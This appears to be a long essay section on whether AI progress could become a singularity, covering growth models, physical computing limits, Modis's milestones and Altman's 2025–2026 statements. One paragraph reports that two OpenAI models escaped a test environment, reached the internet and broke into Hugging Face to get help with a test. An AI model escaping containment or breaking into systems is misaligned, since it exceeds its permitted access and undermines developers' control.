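The test's longest tasks take people about 16 hours, and METR warns against using the current version to estimate longer horizons. A curve that seemed to be heading for infinity would therefore almost immediately go beyond the range anyone could check.

Time horizons also aren't directly connected to the Zeno condition. They measure how long a system can work without failing, and a system that can work reliably for a year doesn't necessarily finish a training run any sooner. The time between generations of AI systems is more informative for Ord's question.

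A model in which computational efficiency becomes infinite does not show that AI would then be better than people at everything. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Ord thinks performance could level off in fields without such checks, even with unlimited computing power.

### What early data could show

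Rising growth rates are a tempting but inconclusive test for an intelligence explosion, because growth can keep speeding up without ever becoming vertical. Suppose a measure of AI, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Under the equation dA/dt = kA^r, a growth rate that keeps rising implies hyperbolic growth, which has a vertical asymptote. But if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is more than a thousandfold in the first year and a few trillionfold in two, but it has no vertical asymptote.

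No finite run of data can show whether growth will become vertical without a strong assumption about the formula. Both the blow-up condition and the Zeno condition depend on what happens all the way to infinity, and growth can speed up or slow down after the data ends. In the example with the one-month minimum, someone looking back from month 46.5 would have seen five doublings, each taking half as long as the one before. They would have seen the same five doublings if there were no minimum and growth was going to become infinite six weeks later.

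The same problem affects the estimates of the return on research. A value above 1 over some period is evidence for an explosion, and a value below 1 is evidence against it, but neither shows what the return will be after AI has improved a thousandfold. Ord also warns that the models are extremely sensitive near their thresholds, while measurements of intelligence are rough. The estimate for software research, 1.2, is close to the threshold of 1, and its range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes values on both sides.

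He suggests tracking how the return changes over time, and how quickly and how far generation times can fall. Governments could require leading AI companies to report how long their main training runs take. These reports could show whether those times are still shrinking or have reached a minimum, though they would not predict an infinity.

Even if Ord's argument against a vertical asymptote is right, AI progress could still be dangerously fast. If people alone would produce progress A(t), and AI made that progress ten times faster, the result would be A(10t). A quantity that used to double every two years would double about every ten weeks. The growth would still be exponential, with no asymptote, but each year would bring a decade's worth of new capabilities. Safety research and lawmaking might not speed up nearly as much. A company a few months ahead of its rivals would have the equivalent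 of a few years' lead at the earlier pace.

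## The case against unbounded growth: S-curves and physical limits

Most people who build models with a vertical asymptote expect something to stop the growth before it reaches infinity. The dispute is about how far growth will get before it stops. Theodore Modis, the physicist whose list of milestones Kurzweil used, argues that the pace of change is already near its peak. The laws of physics also set a ceiling, but computers could become a trillion times faster and still be far below it.

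### Modis's milestones

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, used his milestones to argue that the acceleration was about to end.

Modis had collected 302 events from fifteen timelines, including one by the astronomer Carl Sagan and one from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. The events clustered around certain dates, and he condensed the clusters into 28 milestones. The list runs from the big bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated together to 1995.

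To turn dates into amounts of change, he assumed that a milestone's importance equals the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He also assumed that all 28 are about equally important. The change is then

ΔC = I/Δt

where I is the importance they all share and Δt is the time until the next milestone. For example, he put the industrial revolution 223 years before 2000, modern physics 100 years before, and nuclear energy and the transistor 50 years before. The gaps are 123 and 50 years, so modern physics counts as about two and a half times as much change as the industrial revolution.

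Modis plotted the change at each milestone against the milestone's number, then fitted an exponential curve and a bell-shaped curve that represents the growth rate of a logistic. The bell-shaped curve rises almost exponentially at first, peaks at the logistic's inflexion point and then falls. It fitted slightly better, but Modis considered this weak evidence. The two curves differ much more in their forecasts than in how well they fit the data.

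| Milestone | Date on the exponential | Date on the logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

If change follows the exponential curve, a new milestone arrives every six days by 2022, and the total change is infinite less than a year later. On the logistic curve, the rate of change peaked in the mid-1990s, so people born in the 1940s could see three milestones in an 80-year lifetime, more than anyone before or after them.

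The word "exponential" is misleading here because Modis's curve is exponential in the milestone's number, not in time. Each gap between milestones is about half as long as the one before, so infinitely many milestones fit into a finite period. In calendar time, this is hyperbolic growth. Bellina and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to essentially the same list, and their curve reaches infinity in 2029. Modis therefore compared a logistic with a finite-time singularity. He did not test growth at a constant percentage a year or Kurzweil's double exponential.

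### How the forecasts turned out

The prediction of a finite-time singularity failed. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update to his first article on the subject twenty years earlier, Modis pointed out that an exponential fit implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but none had appeared. He still expected the next milestone around 2033, perhaps a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

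In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) now dates the AI milestone to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic forecast and fourteen years later than the exponential one. The logistic forecast did better overall, because the exponential one also predicted four more milestones before the end of 2021. But the logistic forecast overestimated the wait between 1995 and the AI milestone by a third.

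The 2026 paper uses a shorter list of 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, and fits the bell-shaped curve to the first 13. The next milestone now comes around 2050. It would likely involve bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, and Modis expects it to bring less change than AI. Modis's *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* reached a similar date a year earlier. On the fitted curve, the two gaps between milestones after 2050 last about 35 and 57 years.

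The peak has moved as well. In 2012 Modis put it in the mid-1990s, and in 2026 he put AI at the highest point. The peak moved forward by more than the fourteen years between the two papers, much as the date of infinite population receded after 1974.

All 13 points in the new fit lie before the peak, so the predicted decline depends on the choice of curve. Modis justifies that choice by comparing society to a cup of coffee with cream. Cream floating on coffee is simple to describe, the swirls that form as they mix are complicated, and the fully mixed cup is simple again. He suggests that society's complexity also rises and then falls as disorder increases, though he accepts that the relationship does not hold rigorously in every case. The analogy shows how complexity could peak, but it can't be used to estimate when.

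His 2012 forecasts for individual trends are easier to check, and most of them were too low:

- *Internet use*: Modis expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years, followed later by another wave of growth. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world's people were online, and there had been no long pause.
- *Computer chips*: He expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. The largest processors then had a few billion transistors. By 2024 some AI processors had about 200 billion, although these combined two large chips in one package.
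- *The American economy*: He expected growth to slow progressively from 2013. It averaged about 2.4% a year from 2012 to 2024, compared with 1.8% in the previous ten years.
- *Microsoft Windows*: The time between new versions had been shrinking, which he took as a sign that the technology was running out of improvements. Windows 10 then lasted more than six years, longer than any earlier version.

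### Why the location of the peak is so uncertain

Modis's measure depends entirely on dates, and changing the date of one milestone can reverse the result. If the AI milestone is dated to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins, the last gap is 17 years instead of 28. The amount of change assigned to the internet milestone then rises by about 65%, and the acceleration has not slowed.

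Modis was open about the weaknesses of his data. One of the timelines came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. He also considered whether the acceleration was an illusion, since people remember more events from the recent past than from the distant past. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed with someone who told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on the list.

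Other histories have the same slant. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky notes that Isaac Asimov's chronology of discoveries starts in 4 million BC but devotes 553 of its 654 pages to the years after 1500. He accepts that such books may favour the recent past but thinks the overall picture is right, partly because economic growth shows a similar pattern.

A bias towards recent events would exaggerate the acceleration Kurzweil sees in the list. But historians may need decades to recognise a milestone, which would make the latest gap between milestones look too long and falsely suggest a slowdown. The list is therefore poor evidence for either man's forecast.

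Modis also argues more generally that "There are no exponentials. There are only S-curves." When a logistic curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential it resembled at first is higher by the fraction p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling the difference is 15%, which he considers large enough to notice. He also argues that a growing quantity can't seriously affect society until it reaches roughly 10% of its ceiling. In his examples of oil, computer chips and population, the threshold was between 7% and 13%. Any trend already transforming society would therefore grow at most 14-fold from its current level.

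A technology can have large effects long before it nears its limits. By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005. The ceiling on computing power per dollar is at least as high as the 2023 level, so the 2005 level was less than 0.01% of it. Yet by 2005 computers had already changed most offices and many homes.

Modis's own population curves show how hard it is to find a ceiling from the early part of an S-curve. Data since 1900 fit a logistic that levels off at around 9 billion people. When he fitted a logistic to the last two thousand years, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion, which the population would reach around 2700. He gave this figure an uncertainty of up to 75% and warned that such a distant forecast was closer to fiction than science.

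Kurzweil answered the S-curve argument by saying that new technologies keep replacing old ones. Modis replied that a series of small S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off. In a finite world, growth must eventually level off, but the small curves don't show how high the large one will reach.

### Heat and energy

Physics can set a ceiling without any need to fit a curve. One limit, discovered by the physicist Rolf Landauer, concerns the heat that a computer gives off. Erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, must release at least

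kT ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

The limit exists because the basic laws of motion never turn two different states into the same state. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that when a computer resets a memory cell to 0, a trace of the cell's earlier value must remain somewhere else, usually in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Ordinary computers lose information all the time. The AND operation, for example, takes two bits and returns one, which often isn't enough to determine what the two bits were.

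Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. The NOT operation changes a 0 to a 1 and a 1 to a 0, so it loses no information and has no minimum energy requirement. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that computers could in principle do every calculation with reversible steps like this. They would still need energy to erase their errors.

Lloyd also derived a limit on speed. Any operation has to move part of the computer from one state to another that is clearly different. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to do this, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The maximum number of operations per second is therefore

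2E/πħ

A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy (E = mc²). Dividing twice that energy by πħ gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Using more processors in parallel does not raise the total, because each gets a smaller share of the energy and runs more slowly.

Nobody knows how to build such a machine. Its contents would be at about a billion degrees, and Lloyd compares them to a small piece of the Big Bang. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the sun. A kilogram of matter whose atoms stayed intact could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. That is about fifty billion times slower than the ultimate limit, but 10²⁵ times faster than a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second.

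### Why expansion into space is cubic

Lloyd's limit applies to each kilogram, so a civilisation could go beyond it by collecting more matter. If it spreads in every direction at speed v, which can't exceed the speed of light, after t years it fills a sphere with the volume

V = (4/3)π(vt)³

If a civilization expands in all directions at a constant speed and matter is spread evenly, the resources within its reach grow with the cube of time. Their yearly growth rate is then about 3/t, where t is the number of years since expansion began. The rate falls from 3% after a century to 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand. Expanding faster makes the sphere larger but doesn't change the growth rate at any given time. Exponential growth in the use of matter must therefore eventually exceed the supply.

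Real expansion would be less smooth. The nearest star beyond the sun is more than four light years away, so the first gain would come only after a long wait. Most of the galaxy's stars also lie in a fairly flat disc. Once the sphere was wider than the disc is thick, the number of stars in it would grow roughly with the square of time. Ord points out that the sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy. If a superintelligence needed a galaxy's resources to reach some higher level, it would have to wait a very long time.

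### Karnofsky's galaxy of economies

Karnofsky uses the speed of light to show that even ordinary economic growth can't last. If the world economy keeps growing by 2% a year, after 8,200 years it will be

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

times its present size. The galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, even on a high estimate of its mass, and is too large for anyone to leave within 8,200 years. Every atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's.

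Energy would run out sooner if its use also kept growing. Karnofsky cites a calculation in which energy use grows by 2.3% a year, a little less than the American average since the 1600s. At that rate, it would equal the sun's entire output within 1,400 years and that of all the galaxy's stars within 2,500.

Some readers replied that the economy can keep growing without using more matter, because people can keep finding better uses for the same atoms. Karnofsky answered in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* with a deliberately extravagant example. He imagined that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy becomes a person who enjoys a whole year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that level of value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 years because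 he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) For growth to continue at that rate for another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to become about 20 billion times better.

He says he never meant this as proof that 2% growth can't last 8,200 years. But it does shift the burden of argument, because the only reason to expect such growth is a trend a few hundred years old. *This Can Go On*, a response to the original essay, also accepts that 2% for that long "seems unfeasibly high".

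In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky argues that a limit thousands of years away is relevant to the present century because he tries to see history as an observer billions of years old would. On that scale, today's growth has only just begun and can't last long. He considers three ways it could end: growth could stagnate, a catastrophe could destroy the economy, or growth could speed up until it met the limits. He doesn't think stagnation is the most likely. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach the same limits in about 250 years, and if it doubled every month, in about 20.

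### How far AI could improve

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, gives a more detailed estimate for AI. It measures progress in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently software uses it. Software that needs a tenth of the computing for the same result counts as a tenfold gain, just as ten times as many chips would.

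For software, Forethought used an estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime. It assumed that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹. AI could therefore become 100,000 times more efficient if it learned as much from each operation as the brain does. But people spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. Allowing for this multiplies the possible gain by a further 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, which puts the midpoint for the total gain at about 10¹².

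For chips, the estimate depends on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. A simple arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers erases roughly ten bits, so one joule could power 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Present chips manage about 10¹³ per joule, so efficiency could rise by a factor of about three million. The current kind of chip could improve by a factor of only about 200, and the rest would require a new technology. Reversible computing could go further because it avoids erasing bits.

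The number of chips could also grow. AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these two increases would power 300,000 times as many chips like today's. Capturing all the sun's output in space would multiply that number by another billion.

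If all these improvements happened, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 10²³ using energy collected on Earth, or 10³² using all the sun's energy. The software figure is the least certain because it depends on a comparison between brains and computers that nobody can yet make accurately. Even if that figure is a million times too high, software could still improve a millionfold.

### Whether human intelligence is near the top

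More computing doesn't necessarily mean much more intelligence. Chalmers accepted that physics and the principles of computation may limit intelligence, but saw little reason to think that human minds are near that limit. He argued that it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached it.

This argument gives good reason to think that intelligence can exceed the human level, but it doesn't show that machines will exceed it by much. Each improvement might be smaller than the last, which Good's argument didn't rule out either.

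In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputed the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He wrote that such an unusual claim needs strong evidence, which he did not think Chalmers or Bostrom had supplied. He argued that growth could slow because good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and physics limits how small and efficient chips can become. He also argued that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear improvement in what computers can do, as in chess.

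The chess example depends on the logarithmic Elo scale, and nobody knows whether a logarithmic scale is right for intelligence. A more serious obstacle is that new ideas become harder to find, but the estimates that Eth and Davidson used for AI software don't settle whether this would outweigh the extra research that better AI can do. Thorstad is right that the evidence for an intelligence explosion is thin, but these objections aren't strong enough to rule one out.

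Ord adds that growth could stop at several levels. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, where even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and could lose a game from a bad enough position. Lower ceilings could come from the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network or a lack of training data, especially about skills people can't put into words. AI could also stall earlier because of flaws in the system that began the process. Two intelligence explosions might therefore end at very different levels. People who assume the final system would be perfectly rational have overlooked this possibility.

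### How much room the ceilings leave

To make these ceilings easier to compare, the table shows how many doublings it would take to reach each one. It counts from the level at the time of each estimate, except for Lloyd's limits, where it counts from 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of a modern AI chip.

| Ceiling | Room for growth | Doublings | Time at one doubling every two years | Time at one doubling a month |
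|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest that Modis allows for a trend already changing society | 14 times | 4 | 8 years | 4 months |
| Best version of the current kind of chip | 200 times | 8 | 15 years | 8 months |
| Chips at Landauer's limit | 3 million times | 22 | 43 years | 2 years |
| Software, according to Forethought | 10¹² times | 40 | 80 years | 3 years |
| Software and chips, with energy from Earth | 10²³ times | 76 | 153 years | 6 years |
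| A kilogram of ordinary matter | 10²⁵ times | 83 | 166 years | 7 years |
| Software and chips, with all the sun's energy | 10³² times | 106 | 213 years | 9 years |
| Lloyd's ultimate limit for a kilogram | 5 × 10³⁵ times | 119 | 237 years | 10 years |

The table shows why a ceiling is a weak argument against a steep rise, although its rows measure different things and engineers may never get close to the higher limits. At the traditional pace of one doubling every two years, computers would take about 240 years to reach Lloyd's limit. Lloyd made a similar calculation and got 250 years, but he thought the trend was highly unlikely to last.

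Growth can also follow a hyperbola for most of its course before reaching a physical limit. Suppose the first doubling of speed takes two years and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a limit, speed would become infinite after 20 years. Lloyd's limit would stop this growth only about 40 minutes before that point. The minimum generation time would slow growth much earlier by making each step take longer, even though the machine would still be below Lloyd's limit.

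Rejecting infinite growth is therefore a much weaker claim than predicting an early plateau. Vinge, Kurzweil, Ord and Forethought reject infinite growth but take seriously the possibility of enormous growth before any limit is reached. Karnofsky even uses the limits to argue that the present is an unusual time and that explosive growth is a real possibility. Thorstad doubts that rapid growth would last long enough to produce a singularity, whatever the physical limits are.

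Modis goes furthest, having expected computing power to stop at least 25 orders of magnitude short of the 10⁵⁰ operations per second that Kurzweil foresaw, mostly because people would no longer want more, just as they stopped asking for thinner pocket calculators. His argument needs a ceiling close to the present level, but no known law of physics sets one. The ceiling would have to come from people's wishes, costs or the difficulty of research, which are much harder to measure than the energy in a kilogram of matter.

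## Altman's statements of 2025 and 2026 that the singularity is arriving

Modis expects the pace of change to slow, but Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects it to rise and has said three times that the singularity has begun or is about to. In June 2025 he wrote that the takeoff had started. In July 2026 he said that we were in the singularity, and in December 2026 that we were on the eve of it. Each statement could be true without anything becoming infinite, but the last two conflict unless he used "singularity" in different senses.

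### One smooth curve

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole beyond which nothing can return. Someone crossing the event horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing special, and Altman likewise found life close to superintelligence "much less weird" than he thought it should be.

Altman described progress as a long exponential that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is "one smooth curve". Kelly had used this property of exponentials to object to Kurzweil. The objection also applies to Altman, because such a curve gives no reason to date a takeoff to 2025 rather than 1995.

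Altman said the singularity was arriving because AI had begun to speed up AI research. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and acknowledged that it differed from a system rewriting its own code without human help. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the horizon to be the point where AI begins to improve itself, a process that was still at an early stage by Altman's own account.

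If the loop works well, the percentage growth rate will rise and growth will outpace the old exponential. Altman imagined researchers doing a decade's work in a year, or even in a month. The curve could still be smooth, but it would no longer look the same from every date. The essay therefore describes a steady exponential in one place and faster growth in another, and Altman gave no point at which either would end. He wrote that progress would keep accelerating and that people were about to find out how far beyond human intelligence machines could go.

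### From "in the singularity" to its eve

Altman made the second statement in *Sam Altman* (Morse, 2026), an episode of the podcast Relentless about founding start-ups, released on 25 July. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said, adding that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch, but not seriously.

Reporters defined "singularity" differently. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, described a threshold at which AI surpasses people. These are separate events, because AI could speed up its own development while remaining worse than people at many things, or surpass people while they still did most of the research.

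A few days before the episode came out, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to get help with a test. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this did not prove that the singularity had arrived. The models were still pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. The break-in is evidence of how well developers control their systems, but it is little evidence of how fast those systems are improving.

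An article from the University of Sydney rejected Altman's claim, arguing that a singularity requires machines that exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves. It noted that a language model's network stops changing once training ends. This is a weak objection to Good's loop, because a model with a fixed network can still help design its successor.

The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus as saying that none of the chief executives making such claims "has actually defined what they mean". Marcus also doubted that later generations would pick out one moment as the singularity.

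Altman's third statement came on 6 December, in a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman agreed with "the SF crowd" (people in San Francisco) that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". He expected the next generation of models to invent things that nobody could have invented before, given enough computing power and some way to learn from results. His examples included video games, new chips and space elevators.

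Even within that conversation, he may have used the word "singularity" in two ways. In one Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), he says that the strangest part of living through the singularity so far is how odd time feels, but in another, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he speaks only of living through a great change.

In the second translation, Altman also says that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly well and people in 2020 could still roughly foresee 2025, but that he could not confidently predict 2029. This describes Bostrom's prediction horizon coming closer over time. But in his 2025 essay, Altman wrote that in 2020 an accurate forecast of 2025 would probably have sounded crazier than his predictions for 2030 did in 2025. If the essay was right, the horizon was already less than five years away in 2020, and it may not have moved much since.

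| Statement | What "singularity" has to mean |
|---|---|
| June 2025: the takeoff has started | A gradual period in which progress speeds itself up |
| July 2026: we are in it | The same period, or a threshold that AI has already crossed |
| December 2026: we are on its eve | An event still to come, such as AI that can run its own development |

If "singularity" has the same meaning throughout, the July and December statements contradict each other, because something already under way in July cannot be about to begin in December. All three statements can be true if Altman meant a period in the first two and an event in the third. In Ord's phases of an intelligence explosion, AI would already be taking over research, and the much faster growth that follows would be about to start. On this reading, the July statement is much less dramatic than the headlines suggested, because it adds little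 to what Altman had written a year earlier.

### A ceiling by agreement

In December Altman also wanted to restrain the process. Stanciuc reports that a week before the podcast, he and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. In the interview he called for "common limits" on how fast and how far recursive self-improvement may go. He said he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong for people if a company started the full process. As a "natural-born tech accelerationist", he found this conclusion hard to accept, according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026).

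These limits would change the shape of the curve. If the laboratories agreed that AI could be at most ten times as capable as people, on some scale, AI would climb steeply to that level and then rise more slowly, only as fast as people improved. Altman did not think the limit had to be permanent, because he expected people to get smarter through better explanations from machines or through advances in biology and brain interfaces. Such an agreement could provide the nearby ceiling that Modis's argument required.

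Such an agreement would need a measure of a model's ability. OpenAI has begun to publish the *perplexity* of its internal models, and 凤凰网 reports that Altman was discussing a limit based on this measure with other laboratories. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A value of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

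Perplexity can never fall below 1, and it will stop falling well above 1 because most text contains details that nobody could predict. Its graph must therefore level off, even if the models' practical abilities keep growing. Small improvements near the bottom might matter a great deal, which would make it hard to decide where to put the limit.

Ben Horowitz, one of the hosts, pointed out that no company could stop by itself and that laboratories around the world would have to act together. Altman was fairly optimistic that they would agree.

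### A test score that rose almost vertically

Mathematics provides the best evidence for a jump. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath test, and the best AI system scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch AI then said that the test could no longer distinguish between the best systems.

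On a chart of the past decade, that rise would look vertical and then level off, because no system can score more than 100% on the test.

The wall does not require acceleration either, because steady exponential growth in the odds of success (the number of problems a system solves for each one it misses) produces a logistic curve in the score. The odds rose from about 1/19 to about 41 in fourteen months, which is between nine and ten doublings, or about one every six weeks. If they doubled at that pace throughout, the score took about nine months to go from 10% to 90% and then almost stopped rising, while the odds kept doubling. The first and last scores are not enough to establish whether the growth was steady, and the revision of the test makes the comparison less exact.

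Open problems have no maximum score. In his 2025 essay Altman had expected systems with "novel insights" to arrive in 2026, and by the autumn they clearly had:

- On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours.
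- On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).
- On 26 October OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve a basic problem in logic. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

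The October manuscripts also show that AI still had much room to improve in mathematics after its test scores levelled off. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. By that count, the model made progress on roughly 9% of them, a month after another OpenAI model had solved almost everything in Tier 4.

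These results are strong evidence of a sudden change in what AI can do. Altman said in December that hardly any expert in AI or mathematics had predicted them at the start of the year. He recalled watching a model write more than ten million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, within a few hours.

They are much weaker evidence about the growth curve. Solved problems vary widely in difficulty, and researchers have no common unit for adding them up. Some of the change may also come from using more machines at once. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do about a hundred years of continuous work. Multiplying the number of agents by ten thousand again would require a hundred million of them. A company can make such a jump once or twice, but each repetition costs thousands of times more unless computing becomes much cheaper.

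The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the first result, saying OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, part of the idea came from people, and the result is weaker evidence that AI can choose its own research direction.

### Why the economy has not jumped

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). That is fast for a rich country, but at that rate output would take more than sixteen years to double. It is about a seventh of the 30% that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive. The figure also covers only one quarter, in which output rose by about 1%.

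Part of this growth came from companies' heavy investment in equipment for building AI rather than from using it, so productivity is a better measure of what workers achieve with the new tools. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. This growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, so Nordhaus would still find no sign of accelerating productivity.

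Timing explains some of the gap. The third quarter ended on 30 September, before OpenAI released either its 722 manuscripts or its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so nobody could have built a business on them by then. The figures also cannot show how the economy would have done without AI, so they do not prove that AI has had no effect so far. They do rule out a jump in output like the one in mathematics.

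One explanation is that people and companies are slow to change how they work. In August, a month after announcing that the singularity had arrived, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he had misjudged several things and that AI was not changing the world so quickly. 新浪网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) summarises the reason as inertia in adopting AI. Max More had predicted this kind of delay in 1998. If adoption is the main obstacle, productivity should rise as companies reorganise, even if the models stop improving.

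Bottlenecks would last longer in medicine and engineering, which need experiments, than in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without waiting for anything in the outside world. Altman expected large advances in biology and medicine next, but said he had no strong sense of how much physical experiments would slow them down. Sanders gives the example of rentosertib, a drug for lung disease that Insilico Medicine created with generative AI. Its latest trial is expected to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks. A better model might design the next drug in a day, but would not by itself shorten the trial.

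Jones and Tonetti's reasoning about weak links implies that even unlimited progress in mathematics would add little to GDP directly, because research mathematics is a tiny part of the economy. Mathematical results could add more if they led to better chips, materials or AI systems, but each of those has its own bottlenecks.

Altman's other explanation is that GDP measures the wrong thing. He expects AI to be "massively deflationary", so that GDP might fall while people's lives get much better. This is possible for GDP in current dollars, because falling prices reduce what people spend. But the 4.3% figure is adjusted for inflation, and cheaper goods would normally raise it. To explain the gap, AI would have to produce benefits that statisticians miss, such as free services or better quality at the same price. Statisticians surely miss some of these benefits, but nobody has shown that they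 miss enough for a singularity to be absent from the GDP figures.

The argument also makes Altman's forecast harder to test, because GDP cannot count against a singularity if both rising and falling GDP are compatible with one. Health records could test his more specific prediction that within a few decades people would find it unimaginable to feel horrible for days after catching a cold at a party.

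### What Patel and Erdil expect next

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought his forecast forward because of the results in mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

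Many readers objected, including one who used AI at work every day and saw nothing of the kind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agreed that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He had argued this for a year and a half, and thought it "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work. His forecast depends on how AI will affect AI research, so ordinary productivity figures do not contradict it.

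Ege Erdil, one of the two researchers who in 2023 reviewed the case for explosive growth, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

The two forecasts are partly compatible, because full automation includes work such as nursing and plumbing and could come years after AI surpasses experts at intellectual work. A one in five chance within about two years is also substantial. But Patel treats mathematics as a preview of AI research, and the two fields differ in how quickly researchers can test an idea. A computer can check a finished proof almost immediately, while finding out whether a new training method produces a better model can take months. Small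 experiments are quicker, but their results may not hold at full scale.

Neither the FrontierMath score nor the GDP figures can settle this, because the score has no room left to rise and output could stay ordinary for years under either forecast. An earlier test will come in late 2028, by which time Patel expects AI to do research as well as the best people in the field. If it does, and each new generation of models also takes less time to develop than the last, Erdil's 20% will look too low. If leading laboratories still depend on their best human researchers, Patel's date for every other field will be hard to defend.

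Altman's proposed limits could make the test inconclusive. If the laboratories adopt them before 2028 and progress then levels off, forecasters will not know whether AI reached a limit of its own or was held back by the limits its developers agreed on.
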